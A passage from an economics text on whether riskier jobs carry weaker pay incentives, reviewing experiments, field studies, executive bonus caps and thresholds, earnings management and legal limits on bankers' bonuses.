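Corgnet and colleagues removed as many of these complications as they could. Nobody played the principal, so neither fairness nor the principal's attitude to risk could influence the contract. Effort was a sum of money, and the computer always chose the best amount for the agent, so everyone had the same known cost of effort and nobody could work harder to make up for bad luck. The 237 participants, students in France, decided only how much fixed pay they needed to accept each contract.

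They faced 30 contracts, which gave them 30%, 50% or 70% of output, and the alternative was always a certain €10. For example, with a 70% share, the best effort earned the agent €9.80 and cost her €4.90. In one version, a shock then added or subtracted €2.10 with equal probability, so after the cost of effort she was left with €2.80 or €7.00 on top of her fixed pay. A risk-neutral agent would need €5.10 in fixed pay, so an agent who held out for €6.00 was asking for 90 cents to bear the risk. In a noisier version, the two amounts were €2.10 and €7.70. The average was the same, so any further increase in the fixed pay she wanted was compensation for the extra noise. Other contracts made the good shock rarer and larger, or more common and smaller. At the end, the computer picked one of the 30 choices and paid it for real.

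The table sorts the 3,555 pairs of choices by the agent's attitude to risk under the smaller shock and shows how the fixed pay she wanted changed when the shock got larger.

| Attitude under the smaller shock | Pairs of choices | Wanted more | Wanted the same | Wanted less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk averse | 1,776 | 51% | 27% | 22% |
| Risk neutral | 723 | 32% | 52% | 16% |
| Risk seeking | 1,056 | 60% | 23% | 17% |

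Expected utility theory predicts the first answer for risk-averse choices, the second for risk-neutral ones and the third for risk-seeking ones, but only 41% of the pairs fit. The bottom row is the most surprising, because people who seemed to enjoy a small risk usually wanted compensation for a larger one.

Probability weighting can explain this. Suppose an agent treats a 10% chance of a large gain as if it were 15%, but her utility is concave. When the stakes are small, her utility is almost straight, so the overweighted gain makes the gamble attractive. As the stakes grow, the curvature matters more, and each further increase in risk makes the gamble less attractive. In a numerical example by Corgnet and colleagues, such an agent accepts a contract worth 3.93 on average instead of a certain 4, so she likes the risk on balance. The principal should still cut her share from 1 to 0.76, because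 she would dislike additional risk. Probability weighting also best described 160 of the 237 participants, compared with 66 for expected utility and 11 for the skewness-based theory.

The 60% figure is probably too high, though. The fixed pay an agent wanted under the smaller shock is used both to sort pairs into rows and to judge whether she later wanted more. Someone who carelessly gave too low an answer would count as risk seeking, and her next answer would probably be higher whatever she thought of the shock. Carelessly high answers would have the opposite effect on the top row. The averages are better evidence because such errors largely cancel out. For a 30% share and a good shock with a probability of a third or less, participants were risk seeking on average under the smaller shock. They still wanted more fixed pay on average under the larger one, as they did for every other combination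 of share and odds.

This is good evidence that people demand higher pay when that pay is noisy. They were also more likely to do so when their share was larger, which is why lowering the share is the right response to noise. But no principal had to make that response, so the experiment tests the reasoning behind the prediction but not whether riskier jobs carry weaker incentives.

### What actual contracts look like

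Field data give the theory much less support. Of the 26 field studies that Chowdhury and Karakostas count in Canice Prendergast's reviews, only four find weaker incentives in riskier settings. Araujo, Moreira and Tsuchida summarize his 2002 survey by field in *The Trade-off Between Incentives and Endogenous Risk*. Studies of executives, sharecroppers and franchisees all include positive or insignificant relationships between risk and incentives, but the negative ones all come from studies of executives.

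Aggarwal and Samwick found a negative relationship between risk and incentives in their 1999 study, with executives' pay responding less to performance in companies with more volatile share prices. But even the evidence on executives is mixed. Corgnet and colleagues cite Garen's 1994 study of executive pay among works that show support for the trade-off is scarce.

Counting studies is crude, because an insignificant result may only mean that the data were poor. Still, if noise were the main determinant of how strong incentives are, more than four of the 26 studies should have found weaker incentives in riskier jobs. Economists have offered three main explanations for why so few did, and in each of them risk can still make incentives costly.

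### Uncertain jobs give workers more discretion

Prendergast argues that uncertainty changes who decides what the worker does. An employer who knows what needs doing can assign tasks and check that the worker carries them out. If he doesn't know, he does better to leave the choice to her, but then he can't tell by watching her whether she is doing the right thing, so he pays her by results.

Suppose a sales manager can choose which customer a salesperson visits each day. The right visit is worth $100 and the wrong one nothing. The salesperson always knows which visit is right, but she will make it only if her pay depends on sales, and the manager must then pay her a risk premium.

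| Territory | Chance that the manager picks the right customer | Value if he gives orders | Risk premium if he pays by results | Value if she decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 95% | $95 | $6 | $94 |
| Volatile | 70% | $70 | $12 | $88 |

The manager gives orders and pays a flat wage in the stable territory, and pays by results in the volatile one, even though paying by results costs twice as much there. An economist who saw only sales and pay would find stronger incentives where sales are riskier.

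Prendergast's model leaves out risk aversion, so it can't show how much the risk premium matters. It does suggest looking for the trade-off among workers who have the same freedom to decide, but few pay records show how much freedom a worker has.

### Risk that the agent can reduce

Economists measure the volatility that remains after the agent has tried to reduce it. Araujo and colleagues study an agent who can work to raise average profit and, separately, to reduce its variance. A larger share of the profit gives her more reason to do both. A more risk-averse agent also works harder to reduce the variance.

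In their main example, profit has a standard deviation of σ₀ before the agent acts. With share α and risk aversion θ, she reduces it to

σ₀ / (1 + α²θ)

The principal, who knows she will do this, chooses the share that satisfies

m²(1 − α)(1 + α²θ)² = αθσ₀²

where m is the effect of a unit of ordinary effort on average profit. With m = 1, the solutions are:

| Risk before the agent acts (σ₀) | Risk aversion (θ) | Agent's share | Risk that remains |
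|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 77% | 0.77 |
| 1 | 1 | 68% | 0.68 |
| 1 | 2 | 59% | 0.59 |
| 2 | 1 | 21% | 1.91 |

In the first three rows, the jobs start out equally risky. The more risk-averse agents get smaller shares but also leave less risk, so the data would show higher shares where profits vary more. The effect that the theory is about appears between the second and last rows, where the same agent gets a job with twice the underlying risk and the principal cuts her share from 68% to 21%.

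With other numbers, the share can even rise with risk aversion, because a very cautious agent removes so much risk that incentives cost the employer little. Araujo and colleagues therefore conclude that stronger incentives can go with either higher or lower measured volatility, even when underlying risk always weakens incentives. This problem would affect a study less if it used outside sources of risk, such as rainfall or commodity prices, instead of the variance of a company's profits.

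### Who takes the risky job

People who don't mind risk tend to take risky jobs and are cheaper to motivate with variable pay. Suppose k = 1 and a landlord has a safe crop with σ² = 0.5 and a risky one with σ² = 2. A bold tenant (r = 0.5) grows the risky crop and a cautious one (r = 4) grows the safe crop. By the linear formula, the bold tenant should keep 50% of her harvest and the cautious one 33%, so the riskier crop has the stronger incentive. But if the tenants swapped crops, the bold one should keep 80% of the safe crop and the cautious one only 11% of the risky crop.

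Two historical studies that Dohmen and colleagues describe try to correct for this. Ackerberg and Botticini studied farming contracts in medieval Tuscany, where more risk-averse farmers preferred safer crops. After allowing for that, they found weaker incentives where the crop was more likely to fail. Hilt found the same for American whaling, where cautious sailors chose safer voyages. These are among the better field results supporting the theory, though they depend on how well the researchers modelled who chose which job.

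In *Matching Firms, Managers, and Incentives*, Bandiera, Guiso and colleagues (2015) measured attitudes to risk directly. They surveyed 603 managers in Italian service companies and built an index of how closely each company tied bonuses, promotions and dismissals to performance. Companies one standard deviation higher on the index had managers who were 10% more risk-tolerant than average. These companies were also 16 percentage points more likely to attract highly talented managers.

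More cautious managers had weaker incentives, which supports the prediction about risk aversion. This finding doesn't show whether companies designed contracts to suit their managers or managers chose companies whose contracts suited them. It also doesn't show that riskier companies offer weaker incentives. Bandiera and colleagues also found that family-owned companies tied rewards less closely to performance than widely held ones, by up to 30% of a standard deviation. They think this is because family owners want to keep control. Comparisons of companies also have to account for this motive, which is unrelated to noise.

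### Contracts assigned at random

Assigning contracts by lottery keeps people's choice of contract from biasing the comparison. *Moral Hazard: Experimental Evidence from Tenancy Contracts* (Burchardi, Gulesci and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that did this in Uganda with BRAC, a charity that leased plots to young women who wanted to farm. All 304 tenants signed contracts that let them keep half their harvest. BRAC then raised some tenants' share to 75%. Others kept their half share but were promised cash at harvest time, either a fixed sum or an even chance of a somewhat larger or smaller one.

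Agriculture students estimated the value of the crop before harvest so that tenants couldn't hide part of it. The crop was worth $95 on average in the control group, adjusted for local prices, and 60% more among tenants with a 75% share. In the linear model effort is proportional to the share, so raising the share from 50% to 75% should raise output by 50%, which is well within the margin of error of the 60% estimate. The tenants with the larger share also used more than twice as much fertiliser. The promise of cash had no significant effect on output, which suggests that the larger share raised output through incentives rather than by making tenants richer.

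Tenants promised safe cash produced $18 more than the control group, and those promised risky cash produced $7 less, but neither difference was significant. These results are weak evidence of how farmers respond to risk. The gamble was mild, since the safe payment was 25% of a typical earlier harvest and the risky one was 20% or 30%. Its outcome also didn't depend on the harvest, whereas the risk in a crop share comes from the harvest.

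Burchardi and colleagues had usable harvest data for only 228 tenants in the first season, and in the second season tenants heard about their new terms three months late. The tenants without usable data were spread fairly evenly across the groups, and the main result held under pessimistic assumptions about them.

Tenants with the larger share grew more maize, tomatoes and peanuts, whose yields depend more on rain, but not significantly more beans, the safer crop. Burchardi and colleagues attribute about half of the extra output to this willingness to take risks. Stronger incentives therefore increased risk, whereas they reduce it in the model of Araujo and colleagues, because choosing safer crops meant a smaller average harvest. Anyone who later surveyed these plots would find the highest shares where harvests varied most. That would look like evidence against the theory, even though BRAC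 had set the shares by lottery.

A more recent experiment measures both sides of the trade-off for the same workers. In *Insurance and Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, Herbst (2025) offered people doing data entry online a choice between a standard piece rate and an hourly wage, whose level he varied at random. After they had chosen, he raised the wage of some hourly workers to the highest level on offer and found that higher pay itself did not make them work harder.

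Hourly pay reduced output by 6.3% of the average. Herbst estimates that 61% of the workers valued the insurance of a fixed wage enough to give up some expected pay for it. He also found that higher hourly offers attracted more productive workers, so a low hourly wage attracts mostly slow ones. This gives employers a reason to pay by results even if incentives hardly change effort. He estimates that only 54% of the workers would get hourly jobs in a competitive market.

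Removing the piece rate reduced output by about 6% at the employer Herbst studied, while raising the share by half in Uganda increased output by 60%. The tasks and people were very different, but effort clearly responds much more to pay in some jobs than in others. In the formula for the best share, that responsiveness (1/k) matters as much as noise does. Comparing risky and safe jobs without measuring responsiveness could easily hide the effect of noise or suggest one that isn't there.

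Neither field experiment changed how noisy the job was. An employer with many branches could test the effect of noise by removing the local market's effect from the sales figures of some randomly chosen branches and letting each branch manager set the commission rate. If the prediction is right, the branches with adjusted figures should end up with higher commissions.

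## Pay plans with thresholds and caps

Large companies' annual bonus plans usually combine a threshold, below which an executive gets no bonus, with a cap on the bonus. These plans are well documented because listed US companies publish most of the terms. A plan sets a target for profit or some other measure and a target bonus for reaching it. Above the threshold, the bonus rises with the result until it reaches the cap.

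### The usual executive bonus

Meridian Compensation Partners' *2025 Corporate Governance & Incentive Design Survey* (2025) covers 200 large US companies. At the median, plans based on operating income start paying at 88% of the target and reach their maximum at 112%. A typical plan pays half the target bonus at the threshold and twice the target bonus at the maximum. For an executive with a target bonus of $1 million and a profit target of $1,000 million, this gives:

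| Profit | Bonus | Gain from an extra $1 million of profit |
|---|---|---|
| Below $880 million | nothing | nothing |
| $880 million to $1,000 million | $500,000 to $1 million | $4,167 |
| $1,000 million to $1,120 million | $1 million to $2 million | $8,333 |
| Above $1,120 million | $2 million | nothing |

The last dollar of profit needed to reach the threshold earns her $500,000. Above the target, her bonus rises twice as fast as below it, until it reaches a cap.

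Caps were already normal in the 1990s. In *Executive Compensation*, Murphy (1999) found that 154 of 177 plans (87%) in a 1996–1997 survey had a cap. The most common type paid nothing for performance below 80% of the target, and payments stopped rising at 120%. Consultants call the range between these two points the "incentive zone".

Today 77% of the companies in the Meridian survey set the maximum at exactly 200% of the target bonus. FW Cook's *2025 Top 250 Annual Incentive Plan Report* (2025) puts the share at 68% of plans that disclose a maximum, and that share has hardly changed in six years.

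The result needed for the maximum bonus varies more. According to Meridian, the median is 5% above target for revenue and 15% above target for cash flow. FW Cook explains that companies set a wider range when they are less sure of their forecasts. The theory recommends roughly this if the cap exists because very good results are weak evidence of effort. In that case, the bonus stops rising a certain number of standard deviations above the expected result. But that theory doesn't explain why so many companies, with different risks and executives, choose the same multiple of the target bonus. FW Cook's explanation is that 200% offers a large reward without seeming to encourage excessive risk, and that investors and their advisers generally accept it, so the multiple looks like a ceiling set by convention.

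### How often the limits bind

Few executives reach the cap or fall below the threshold in a given year. The consultancy WTW analyzed payouts from 2013 to 2022 and found that 7% of companies paid the maximum, 4% paid nothing, and about half paid between the target and the maximum, as reported by the Center On Executive Compensation. Peek and Czyzewski (2026), in *Early Filers*, found a median payout of around target at 50 companies whose financial years ended between August and October 2025.

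Individual measures reach their limits more often than whole plans do. Gordon (2025), in *Annual Incentive Plan Design and Trends*, analysed 404 plans at the largest US companies. At least a quarter of the companies that used free cash flow as a measure paid 200% or more of the target for that part of the bonus. An executive can therefore lose her incentive to raise cash flow before her total bonus reaches its cap.

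A cap that rarely binds saves little money. Suppose the profit in the example is normally distributed around the target and exceeds $1,120 million 7% of the time. If the company removed the cap and kept paying $8,333 for each extra $1 million, the average bonus would rise by about $21,000, or 2%. The executive's average gain from raising profit would rise by 9%. Most companies would probably accept that trade if these were the only effects. But the calculation assumes that very high profits are rare. If windfalls were common, removing the cap would cost more, and much of the extra pay would reward luck.

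### Caps on long-term awards

Companies also give executives shares whose number depends on results over several years, usually three. Meridian finds that 77% of companies cap these awards at 200% of target too. This cap limits the number of shares but not their value, so the executive still gains if the share price rises.

Most of these awards depend partly on how the company's shareholder return compares with that of other companies. Of the companies that use this measure, 39% cap the award, usually at the target amount, when shareholders have lost money, however well the company did against the others. That figure has risen by nine percentage points since 2020.

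This limit brings back the market risk that the comparison was meant to remove. By the informativeness principle, an executive who beats her rivals in a falling market should earn about as much as one who beats them in a rising market, unless the market affects how much her results reveal about her effort. Meridian reports that critics say the limit weakens the incentive to outperform in hard times. Supporters say it protects shareholders in downturns. Borch's rule partly supports them if shareholders are risk averse, but under that rule pay should fall gradually with the market, whereas this limit applies as soon as the return drops below zero.

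### Moving profit from one year to another

An executive's incentives depend on where she expects the year's profit to fall on the schedule. If profit in the example is heading for $1,150 million, the last $30 million earns her nothing this year but could earn her $250,000 if delayed until next year. At $870 million, bringing forward $10 million earns her $500,000 and costs her at most about $83,000 next year, unless it makes her miss next year's threshold. At $700 million, she has no hope of a bonus, so she may as well write off everything she can now to make next year's bonus easier to earn.

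Healy (1984), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, tested these predictions on 94 large US industrial companies, 30 of which had plans with an upper limit. He looked at accruals, the difference between reported earnings and the cash that came in. Managers partly control accruals, for example by choosing when to deliver goods or how to allocate factory overheads. Under plans with both a lower and an upper limit, accruals were more often negative when either limit was binding, as if managers were pushing profit into later years.

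Healy's evidence on caps has a statistical problem. He classed a company as above its cap if its cash flow exceeded the cap, but cash flow is also subtracted in calculating accruals, so a company with unusually high cash flow would tend to have low accruals even without manipulation. He therefore also compared companies that had similar cash flows, some with caps in their plans and some without. Relative to companies without caps, accruals were lower at companies above their cap in nine of ten comparisons, and higher at companies that hadn't reached their cap in nine of ten. This is much better evidence, though companies that choose caps may differ in other ways. Healy didn't find the predicted pattern in changes in accounting methods.

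Managers could manipulate some of the caps in his sample. Gulf Oil limited its bonus fund to 10% of the dividends it paid, so managers who had reached the limit could raise it by paying a larger dividend.

According to Murphy, two later studies, both from 1995, confirmed that managers above the cap reduced reported earnings, but found that those below the threshold increased them. He points out that Healy's model had no jump in the bonus at the threshold. When crossing the threshold brings a large bonus, managers should try to reach it as long as they have a realistic chance.

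*Reexamining and Refining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management* (Ma and Olson, 2026, preliminary draft) uses a narrower measure. Every US company estimates its full-year tax rate in the third quarter. Tax is among the last accounts a company closes, and if the rate falls in the fourth quarter, reported profit rises. Applying the third-quarter rate to the year's income gives an estimate of what profit would have been without last-minute adjustment.

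Companies that would otherwise have narrowly missed the threshold tended to lower their tax expense, but almost only when their plan had a jump in pay at the threshold. The effect faded quickly once they reached it. Companies that ended the year below the threshold tended to raise their tax expense, though part of this could be selection, because a higher tax expense also makes a company more likely to end up there. Ma and Olson found no sign that managers above the cap saved profit for later. They attribute the manipulation that does occur there to the executives' shares and options.

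The sample is small and covers only one way of moving profit, so it doesn't rule out that executives above a cap delay sales or spending. But it suggests that the jump at the threshold now causes more trouble than the cap. Companies can remove the jump by starting the bonus at zero. FW Cook finds that 36% of plans do so, up from 31% six years earlier.

Managers have another reason to hold back, because a very good year usually makes the next bonus harder to earn. About three quarters of the companies in FW Cook's report set their profit and revenue targets above the previous year's results. Murphy found that managers smoothed profits from year to year at companies that based targets on their own budgets or past results, but not at companies that used outside standards.

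### A sales force without quotas

Salespeople often earn commission only on sales above a quota and up to a ceiling, and a good period raises the next quota. In *A Structural Model of Sales-Force Compensation Dynamics*, Misra and Nair used three years of data on 87 salespeople at a US company with such a plan to estimate how each person traded off effort against present and future pay. They then used the estimates to predict what the sales force would do under other plans.

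The company then adopted a plan based on their recommendations, without the quota or the ceiling. Revenue rose by 9%, or about $12 million a year, and the salespeople changed their behaviour much as the model had predicted. Rigoglioso (2011) puts the gain from removing quotas at $1 million a month.

This evidence is valuable because few studies of pay plans test their predictions by changing a real plan, but it comes from only one company, and the new plan removed several distortions at once. A salesperson who is far below her quota near the end of a period has no reason to work, whether or not her pay is capped, and one who fears a higher quota may hold back long before she reaches the cap. The 9% is therefore not an estimate of what a company would gain by removing a cap alone.

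### Do executives have the wrong kind of pay?

The bonus is only part of an executive's pay. Shares and options are often worth more, and options make pay convex in the share price. To judge the whole package, economists calibrate the standard model. They choose numbers for the executive's wealth, her risk aversion and the variability of the share price, then calculate the cheapest contract that gives her the same utility and incentive as her real one.

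Ingolf Dittmann and Ernst Maug calculated the best contract for each of a sample of US chief executives in 2007, assuming constant relative risk aversion and a lognormal share price. Chaigneau reports that for 98.7% of them, the best contract combined large shareholdings with a negative number of options. An executive with a negative number of options gives up part of the gain from her shares when the price is high. For many executives in the sample, pay in the best contract stopped rising at high prices.

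This result doesn't show that a cap is best. Dittmann and Maug built their contracts from salary, shares and options, so pay could change slope only at the options' strike price. Under the wage formula, pay would keep rising, but more and more slowly, and a flat top may be the closest their contracts can get to that shape.

The conclusion follows from the condition for convex pay when the share price is lognormal. The condition never holds for an executive whose relative risk aversion γ is 1 or more. For one with γ = ½, it holds only if her total wealth rises by more than 2% for each 1% rise in the share price. If she has $5 million in savings and $5 million in shares, her wealth rises by only 0.5%.

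Both assumptions matter, as the next table shows. It gives the best total wealth, in millions of dollars, for an executive who has $10 million at today's price, where a 1% rise in the price adds 0.5% to her wealth. The right-hand side assumes that the score rises in a straight line with the price, as it does for a gamma distribution. (The comparison holds that 0.5% fixed, so the schedules differ in how much effort they induce.)

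| Share price | Lognormal, γ = ½ | Lognormal, γ = 2 | Linear score, γ = ½ | Linear score, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 6.8 | 5.5 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Today's | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Twice today's | 13.8 | 13.0 | 15.6 | 14.1 |
| Four times today's | 18.1 | 15.4 | 30.6 | 20.0 |

Holding only shares would give her $25 million if the price quadrupled. With γ = ½, she should get more than that if the score is linear, and options would be a sensible way to provide it. If the price is lognormal, she should get much less. At this level of risk aversion, whether options look sensible or wasteful depends on the choice of distribution, and the recommended pay differs most at prices that companies rarely observe.

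Chaigneau instead looked for the preferences under which typical contracts come closest to being optimal. The best fit is an executive with low relative risk aversion that falls further as she gets richer. She needs less and less protection from risk at high share prices, so her pay can keep rising steeply. But this calibration infers executives' preferences by assuming that boards choose roughly the right contracts, so it can't be used to test that assumption.

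Independent evidence suggests that executives dislike risk considerably. Murphy describes programmes that let executives swap salary for other kinds of pay. Companies typically have to offer 20% to 30% more in restricted shares than the salary given up, and 100% to 200% more in options. Some of that premium may reflect the chance of losing the award by leaving, but it is hard to reconcile with near-indifference to risk. The calibrations therefore give a company good reason to prefer shares to options if it only wants to motivate effort. The case is different when the executive also has to choose risky projects, as the model of capped options showed.

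### Why fair pay can fall to zero

In the standard model with a smoothly rising score, pay does not jump at a threshold. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2022), in *A Theory of Fair CEO Pay*, explain the jump by assuming that the executive believes she deserves a certain share of what the company produces. If she gets less, she suffers from the unfairness as well as the lower pay.

Let q be output, ρ her fair share and g the strength of her feelings about fairness. In the simplest version, her utility from a wage w is

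w − g·max(ρq − w, 0)

Suppose output is $100 million, she thinks 2% is fair, and g is 1. Paying her $2 million instead of nothing costs the company $2 million but raises her utility by $4 million, because she also no longer feels underpaid. Each dollar is worth 1 + g to her up to the fair wage and 1 beyond it.

The company compares these values with λ + μ·score, the value to it of giving her one more unit of utility:

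- If (1 + g)(λ + μ·score) is below 1, even a dollar that reduces unfairness isn't worth paying, so she gets nothing.
- If it is above 1 but λ + μ·score is not, she gets exactly her fair share.
- If λ + μ·score is itself above 1, she gets the entire output.

When the score increases with output, a fairness-minded executive's pay jumps from zero to the fair share at some level of output. Unfair pay hurts her so much that it is a powerful threat, so the company pays her nothing after the results that are least likely if she has worked.

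The same preferences can justify performance pay even when motivating effort is not a problem. An executive with good alternatives won't sign unless she expects fair pay over a wide range of results, and fair pay rises with output. This also gives her an incentive to work, at no extra cost to the company. If her alternatives are poor and the company needs no effort from her, it pays the fair share only up to some level of output and a flat wage above it, because fairness costs less to provide when output is low. This is another possible reason for a cap, but it rarely applies to chief executives, since few companies want no effort from them.

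Chaigneau and colleagues compare their contract to performance shares, which it matches better than it does the annual bonus. In the earlier example, the executive's bonus rises from 0.06% of profit at the threshold to 0.18% at the maximum, so it isn't a constant share. Fairness can explain why the bonus jumps at the threshold, but not why it rises so steeply after that.

### Legal limits on bankers' bonuses

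Limits on bankers' bonuses are meant to protect depositors and taxpayers rather than the employer. Depositors and taxpayers can end up with most of the loss if a bank fails, so the bank's owners may themselves want too much risk.

Suppose a bank has $10 million of its owners' money. A trader can earn $10 million for certain, or make a bet that gains $40 million or loses $60 million with equal probability. The bet loses $10 million on average. But the owners can lose only their $10 million, so the bet earns them $15 million on average. If the bet fails, the public pays the other $50 million. A trader who gets 10% of any profit also prefers the bet, because it gives her an average bonus of $2 million instead of $1 million.

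Now suppose the law caps her bonus at her fixed pay of $1.5 million. The safe trade still earns her $1 million, but the bet now earns her $750,000 on average. A risk-neutral trader therefore chooses the safe trade, and a risk-averse one finds the capped bet even less attractive. The main argument for a cap is that it discourages bets like this one.

The owners can get round the limit on bonuses, however. They could raise her fixed pay to $4 million, which would allow the old bonus. They would then owe her the $4 million in bad years too, and the bank would be more likely to fail. Or they could leave her fixed pay alone and give her no bonus for a profit of $10 million and a bonus of $1.5 million for a profit of $40 million. That bonus would be legal, and she would take the bet again, because the law limits the size of a bonus without controlling which results earn it. Requiring banks to use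 more of their owners' money deals more directly with the owners' wish to gamble. Delaying bonuses makes the trader bear more of the later losses.

Since 2014, the European Union has limited bonuses for bank staff whose decisions can significantly affect the bank's risk. Their variable pay can't exceed their fixed pay, or twice their fixed pay if shareholders agree. Colonnello and colleagues found that banks raised fixed pay and that their risk-adjusted performance then worsened, which fits the first of the two workarounds. The finding doesn't support the hope that the limit would make banks safer, although one study of executives can't establish what happened on trading desks.

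The limit still applies in the European Union. The United Kingdom, which had inherited it, abolished it in October 2023. British regulators argued that it had pushed up fixed pay, which banks can't easily cut after losses. They kept the rules that make banks delay part of a bonus and let them take it back.

### Questions to ask about a cap

A board or sales director who is deciding whether to keep a cap could start with these:

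- How many people reach it, and what do they do next? If results bunch just below the cap, or orders arrive in the first week of the new period, people are probably holding back or moving sales. If nobody comes close, the cap may still matter to someone who could make a very large bet.
- What produces results far above the cap? If it is mostly a price rise or one lucky contract, paying more would mainly reward luck. Adjusting the measure for the market may be better than capping it, because that also protects the agent when luck is bad.
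- Does the agent have other reasons to keep going? An executive with many shares still gains from profit above the cap. A salesperson with only a commission doesn't.
- Is more of the measured result always good for the company? Jensen, Murphy and Wruck, in *Executive Pay*, argue that traditional bonus plans encourage managers to ignore the cost of capital and to manage earnings in ways that destroy value. If a manager can raise profit by spending capital that she treats as free, a cap limits the damage, but charging her for the capital deals with the cause.
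- Is the trouble really at the threshold? If so, removing the jump there will probably do more good than changing the cap.
- What would the company pay without the cap? It can apply the uncapped formula to the last ten years of results and see how much more it would have paid, and for which years. If the extra amount is small, a lower rate above the present cap would keep some incentive there at little cost. If one freak year accounts for nearly all of it, a much higher cap would protect the company and rarely affect anyone's work.
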